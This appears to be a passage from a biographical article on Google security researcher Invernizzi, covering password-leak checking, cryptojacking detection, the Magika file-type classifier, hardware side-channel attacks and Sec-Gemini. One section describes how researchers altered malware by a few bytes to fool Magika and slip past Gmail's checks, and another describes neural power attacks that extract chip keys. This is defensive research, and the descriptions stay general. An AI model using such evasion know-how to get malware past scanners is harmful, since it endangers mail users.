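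The privacy protections made the service slow and fairly expensive. A typical check took 8.5 seconds. Hashing took about half of that, and downloading the group of stolen logins took most of the rest, though people could keep browsing in the meantime. The team estimated that serving 500,000 users would cost $85,500 a year. Halving the number of groups would have doubled the number of people each user could be mistaken for, but it would also have nearly doubled the cost and the download time.

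Another limit of the check was that it looked only for exact matches. An attacker who knows a leaked password can also try small variations on it. In *Might I Get Pwned*, Pal and colleagues later worked on a service that could warn about those too.

The paper won a distinguished paper award at USENIX Security. The extension was a test, and the idea soon reached a much larger audience. In March 2020, Wright and Mooney reported in *Protecting Accounts from Credential Stuffing* that Google was building the function directly into Chrome.

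### CoinPolice

In 2020 Invernizzi and Bursztein returned to studying websites that hide what they do, this time looking at cryptojacking. A cryptojacking page secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, performing long calculations in return for digital coins. The visitor pays for the electricity, and the coins go to the site's owner or to a hacker who planted the code.

Mining at full speed makes a computer hot and noisy, so many miners use only part of the processor's power, which is called throttling. Petrov, Invernizzi and Bursztein (2020), in *CoinPolice*, found throttling on 58% of 200 sampled mining sites in 2019. Throttling made the mining harder to notice but saved little phone battery, because a phone that is always calculating can't enter its most efficient resting state.

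CoinPolice detected throttled miners by loading each page five times, at normal speed and with the browser slowed by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. An ordinary page's scripts take longer to run on a slower machine, but a throttled miner does fewer calculations to stay within its limit, so its running time hardly changes. A neural network, a type of classifier that learns patterns from examples, analyzed the timing of the page's five busiest functions.

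Without the slowdown, similar classifiers wrongly flagged more than 23% of harmless pages, because games and animations also repeat the same calculations. The slowdown reduced the false positive rate to 0.74%.

According to the paper's abstract, CoinPolice detected 97.87% of hidden miners, but the detailed results show a miss rate of 3.53%, or a detection rate of about 96.5%. The higher figure is close to the overall accuracy of 97.81% and may be a mistake. The test was also somewhat artificial, because the team created many of the examples by adding mining code to ordinary pages in its own browsers.

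Petrov and colleagues then used CoinPolice to look for miners on the million most popular websites and reported finding them on 6,700. At a false positive rate of 0.74%, a detector would wrongly flag about 7,400 of a million harmless sites, so each result needs a second check before anyone blocks the site.

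## Machine learning for security and the present role

CoinPolice appeared in 2020, the year Invernizzi became a manager, and much of their work since then has also used neural networks. In their *Curriculum Vitae*, they write that they lead "a team of researchers focusing on applied AI for security" in Google's Security Research Group. They also write that they research hardware attacks and defences, and that they helped implement Gmail's spam and malware detection.

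The most recent source for Invernizzi's title, Research Scientist Manager, is a C2D3 biography that was online in February 2026. Google's research profile of them was still online in August but gives no title. No source reports a later job change.

Invernizzi doesn't say how large the team is or who belongs to it, so it is hard to tell which of Google's projects were the team's. C2D3 calls Invernizzi a frequent conference speaker, but no talk or interview in which they give their views on AI has been found.

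### Why Gmail needs to know a file's type

A mail service decides how to handle each attachment based on the file's content type. It may ban some types outright, such as Windows programs, and has to choose a malware scanner for the rest. The most thorough scanners each specialise in one kind of file, such as PDFs or scripts, and use too much computing power to run on every file, as Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) explained in *Magika*.

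Gmail checks attachments in stages, as Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. A quick check first looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, a router (software that identifies the file's type) sends the file to a scanner for that type. If the router mistakes a malicious PDF for a Windows program, it sends the PDF to the scanner for Windows programs, which looks for the wrong things.

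A sender can call a Windows program "invoice.pdf", so the router has to examine the data itself rather than rely on the file's name. The traditional tool for this is "file", a Unix command more than fifty years old, whose library Nazca used. It compares the data with patterns written by hand. This works well for formats with a fixed opening, such as Windows programs, which always begin with the letters MZ, but less well for source code and other text. In an example from Fratantonio and colleagues, "file" labelled a short piece of JavaScript as plain text until they removed the spaces around an equals sign, which don't affect how the program runs.

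Researchers had already tried to replace the handwritten patterns with machine learning. Their classifiers covered between 18 and 75 content types, most of them in formats that "file" already handled well, and were only 53% to 84% accurate. Few people adopted any of them except guesslang, which recognises 54 kinds of text and which Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, uses to guess a programming language.

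### How Magika decides

Magika reads 512 bytes from the beginning of a file, 512 from the middle and 512 from the end. If the file is too short, Magika pads the input. A neural network uses these 1,536 values to calculate a probability for each supported content type, and Magika normally reports the most probable one.

For a 10-megabyte attachment, 1,536 bytes is about 0.015% of the file. Such a small sample can be enough because most formats have a recognisable header or footer, and source code in a given language tends to look similar throughout. Because the sample size is fixed, the network does the same amount of computation for a file of any size. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, take up about 1 MB of memory, and it runs on a single ordinary processor.

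The team trained and tested the first version on 26.5 million files of 113 types. Source code and other text came mostly from GitHub, while programs, documents and archives came mostly from VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. The team labeled each file by its extension, then ran simple checks, such as whether a file labeled as a Windows program began with MZ.

The Magika team chose not to check the labels with existing detection tools. Keeping only the files on which all the tools agreed would have made the test too easy, and relying on one tool would have trained Magika to repeat that tool's mistakes. The team also added files of random bytes labelled "unknown", so that Magika would not have to assign every unfamiliar file to a known type. Adding these files made almost no difference to accuracy on the team's data.

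### How Magika compared with older tools

The team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For PDFs, precision *P* is the share of files labelled as PDFs that really are PDFs, and recall *R* is the share of real PDFs that the tool labels correctly. The score is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A tool can't get a high F1 score by overusing one label. If it labeled every file in a set of 113 equally common types as a PDF, its recall for PDFs would be perfect, but its F1 score for them would be less than 2%.

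Magika had an average F1 score of 99% on 1.2 million files that were not in its training data. The team ran four older tools on the same files: "file", guesslang, and two others that rely on handwritten patterns, exiftool and trid. Magika's lead over the best of them depended heavily on file type.

| Kind of file | Magika's lead on types the older tools support | Magika's lead on all 113 types |
|---|---|---|
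| Binary (programs, images, archives) | 4 points | 9 points |
| Text (source code, web pages) | 22 points | 47 points |
| All files | 12 points | 27 points |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because the last one also penalises the older tools for file types they weren't built to recognise. Magika still had a large advantage on text in the middle column, but the handwritten patterns were nearly as good on binary formats.

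Magika took 5.77 milliseconds per file when processing many at once, faster than every other tool tested except "file", which took 0.75 milliseconds. Speed matters at Google's scale, since Fratantonio and colleagues reported that Gmail and Google Drive used Magika on hundreds of billions of files a week. At the tested speed, 100 billion files a week would keep about 950 processors running around the clock. A much larger model would have been expensive to run on every attachment.

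The 99% figure doesn't directly predict how often Magika is right in Gmail. The test contained about the same number of files of each type, whereas real mailboxes hold far more PDFs than Lisp programs. The team suggested that users weight the results by how common each type is in their own files.

A more serious limitation for security is that the test provides little evidence of how well the detector handles files designed to fool it. The team removed any VirusTotal file that an antivirus engine had flagged as malicious, because malware is more likely to disguise its type, which would have made the labels unreliable.

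Nasr and colleagues quoted some results that Google had reported from its own services. Compared with the earlier system of handwritten rules, Magika improved the F1 score by 12% and allowed Google to send 11% more files to specialised AI scanners for malicious documents. Only 3% of files remained unidentified.

Google published Magika as open-source software, and it has since reached version 1.0. Fratantonio and colleagues noted that a newer version than the one they tested already recognised more than 200 content types. Newer versions use a slightly different network, so the 99% score applies to the first version. VirusTotal has adopted Magika, and in 2024 the team was discussing with the developers of Visual Studio Code whether it could replace guesslang.

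### Fooling Magika with 13 bytes

The Magika team had not designed the model to withstand deliberate deception, and they invited others to look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misjudges them. Gmail adopted Magika anyway, alongside older type detectors, because it was more accurate on many important file types. Gmail's security for those types then depended partly on Magika.

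Nasr and colleagues tested how much this mattered. Seven of the study's ten authors, including Invernizzi, had also written the Magika paper, and the other three came from Google DeepMind. The team altered malicious files so that Magika misidentified them and Gmail sent them to the wrong scanner, which was easier than trying to fool the specialised malware scanners.

The team fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes. They could study the model in full because Google had published it and Gmail was using the same version. With Gmail's permission, they also produced malware samples that passed all of Gmail's checks, and they sent these only to themselves.

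The 90% figure is the rate at which the altered files fooled Magika. Getting malware through Gmail is harder, because an attacker would also have to avoid the signature check and fool the older type detectors. The samples that passed every check show that this was possible, but not how often it would work.

The team then developed a defence, and Google engineers deployed it in Gmail. Against the defended model, even an attacker with considerable resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

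Part of this improvement comes from limiting what the attacker knows. In the first test, the attacker had a complete copy of the model. When evaluating defences, the team assumed that Google could keep a small amount of information secret, much as encryption depends on a secret key. An attacker could still test files against Gmail repeatedly, or develop them on a similar model and hope they also fooled the real one.

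The number of changed bytes is also an imperfect measure of security. An altered photograph has to look the same to a person, but altered malware only has to keep working, so its author may be free to change a thousand bytes. Given enough changes, the team could fool the undefended model every time. They used the number mainly to compare how hard different versions of the model were to attack.

Nasr and colleagues concluded that a company that puts a machine-learning model into a security system should expect attackers to target it, because researchers have studied adversarial examples for more than ten years without finding a complete defence. The company can still make the attack hard enough that the model is no longer the easiest part of the system to defeat. Open-sourcing Magika made the attack easier, but it also let researchers study a real system and improve its defence.

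### Testing whether chips leak their keys

Invernizzi has also used neural networks to attack hardware. A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it is processing. In a power side-channel attack, an attacker measures these variations while the chip signs or encrypts a message, and may be able to work out its secret key without breaking the underlying mathematics.

Chip designers add countermeasures, but it is hard to know whether they work. Testing them usually requires an expert to clean up the measurements and adapt the attack to each new chip. *Generalized power attacks against crypto hardware using long-range deep learning* (listed under *Publications*) introduced GPAM, a neural network that works on unprocessed measurements and needs no manual adjustment for a new target.

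According to the abstract on Google's research profile, GPAM successfully attacked four protected implementations of elliptic-curve digital signatures, which devices use to prove their identity. It also attacked a protected implementation of AES, a widely used encryption method, about as well as the best existing attacks. The team wanted chip designers to be able to run such tests cheaply during development, while they can still fix a leak. It released its data and models so others could repeat the work. The paper lists its six authors, including Bursztein and Invernizzi, alphabetically.

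The project also led to Sedpack, a library for storing the large sets of measurements that such networks learn from. Google's profile credits Invernizzi with a presentation about Sedpack, which covered the team's mistakes in organising its data. Existing file formats often had no place to record details about the measurements, which made published datasets hard to reuse.

Some of Invernizzi's hardware research involves no machine learning. *Hybrid Post-Quantum Signatures in Hardware Security Keys*, which won a best paper award at a 2022 workshop, is about the small devices people use to log in securely. A powerful quantum computer could break the signatures these devices rely on. Invernizzi and eight co-authors combined an established signature method, ECDSA, with Dilithium, a newer one designed to resist quantum computers. The combination stays secure even if one method fails, and the team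 showed it could run on existing devices despite their limited memory and processing power.

### Sec-Gemini

Magika and GPAM are models that each do one job. Sec-Gemini, which Bursztein and Marianna Tishchenko announced in April 2025, is a version of Google's Gemini language model for security analysts. Invernizzi writes in their *Curriculum Vitae* that they "contributed to" it. On their home page, they feature it alongside Magika and describe it as a "research model on agentic security", where "agentic" refers to AI that carries out a series of steps on its own.

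Sec-Gemini combines Gemini with Google's security data. In a demonstration, Google asked it about Salt Typhoon, a hacking group. The model took details of the software flaws involved from OSV, Google's database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, then used data from Mandiant, Google's threat-intelligence business, to connect the flaws with the attackers. An analyst could otherwise spend some time gathering this information before deciding which flaws to fix first.

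According to BetaNews' *Google launches Sec-Gemini v1 AI model to improve cybersecurity defense* (2025), Google reported that Sec-Gemini beat its competitors by at least 11% on a test of knowledge about security threats and by at least 10.5% on a test of identifying the underlying cause of a vulnerability. Those were the competitors of April 2025, so the results do not show how it compares with current models. BetaNews questioned whether the model would be useful in practice.

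Sec-Gemini was free, but Google at first limited it to selected organisations that would test it in their own security work, according to CyberScoop's *Google hopes its experimental AI model can unearth new security use cases*.

That summer, Google announced in *A summer of security* that it was adding Sec-Gemini to Timesketch, its open-source tool for investigating computer break-ins. Investigators often have to search huge amounts of data to establish what happened, and Google wanted the AI to do the first part of this work automatically.

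Sec-Gemini still appeared to be a research project at the beginning of 2026. In an undated post that had received a reply by January 2026, Google Cloud described it as a source of research for the company's commercial security products. Google was applying what it learned to those products through SecLM, a separate AI platform. Sec-Gemini's status later in 2026 is unclear.

It is also unclear how much of the project belonged to Invernizzi's group. Bursztein's *Podcasts* page lists an episode titled "Why DeepMind Built a Security LLM Sec-Gemini and How It Beats the Generalists". Bursztein works at DeepMind, while Invernizzi is in the Security Research Group. The modest claim to have contributed fits a project that involved more than one part of Google.

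Google released further AI models for security in 2026. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presented a model for finding, confirming and repairing software vulnerabilities. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in October Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2% on the vulnerability benchmark SEC-bench Pro, and that Google offered it first to vetted defenders. Invernizzi's *Curriculum Vitae* and home page mention neither model. Those pages may predate both releases, but without other evidence there is no basis for crediting Invernizzi with either model.
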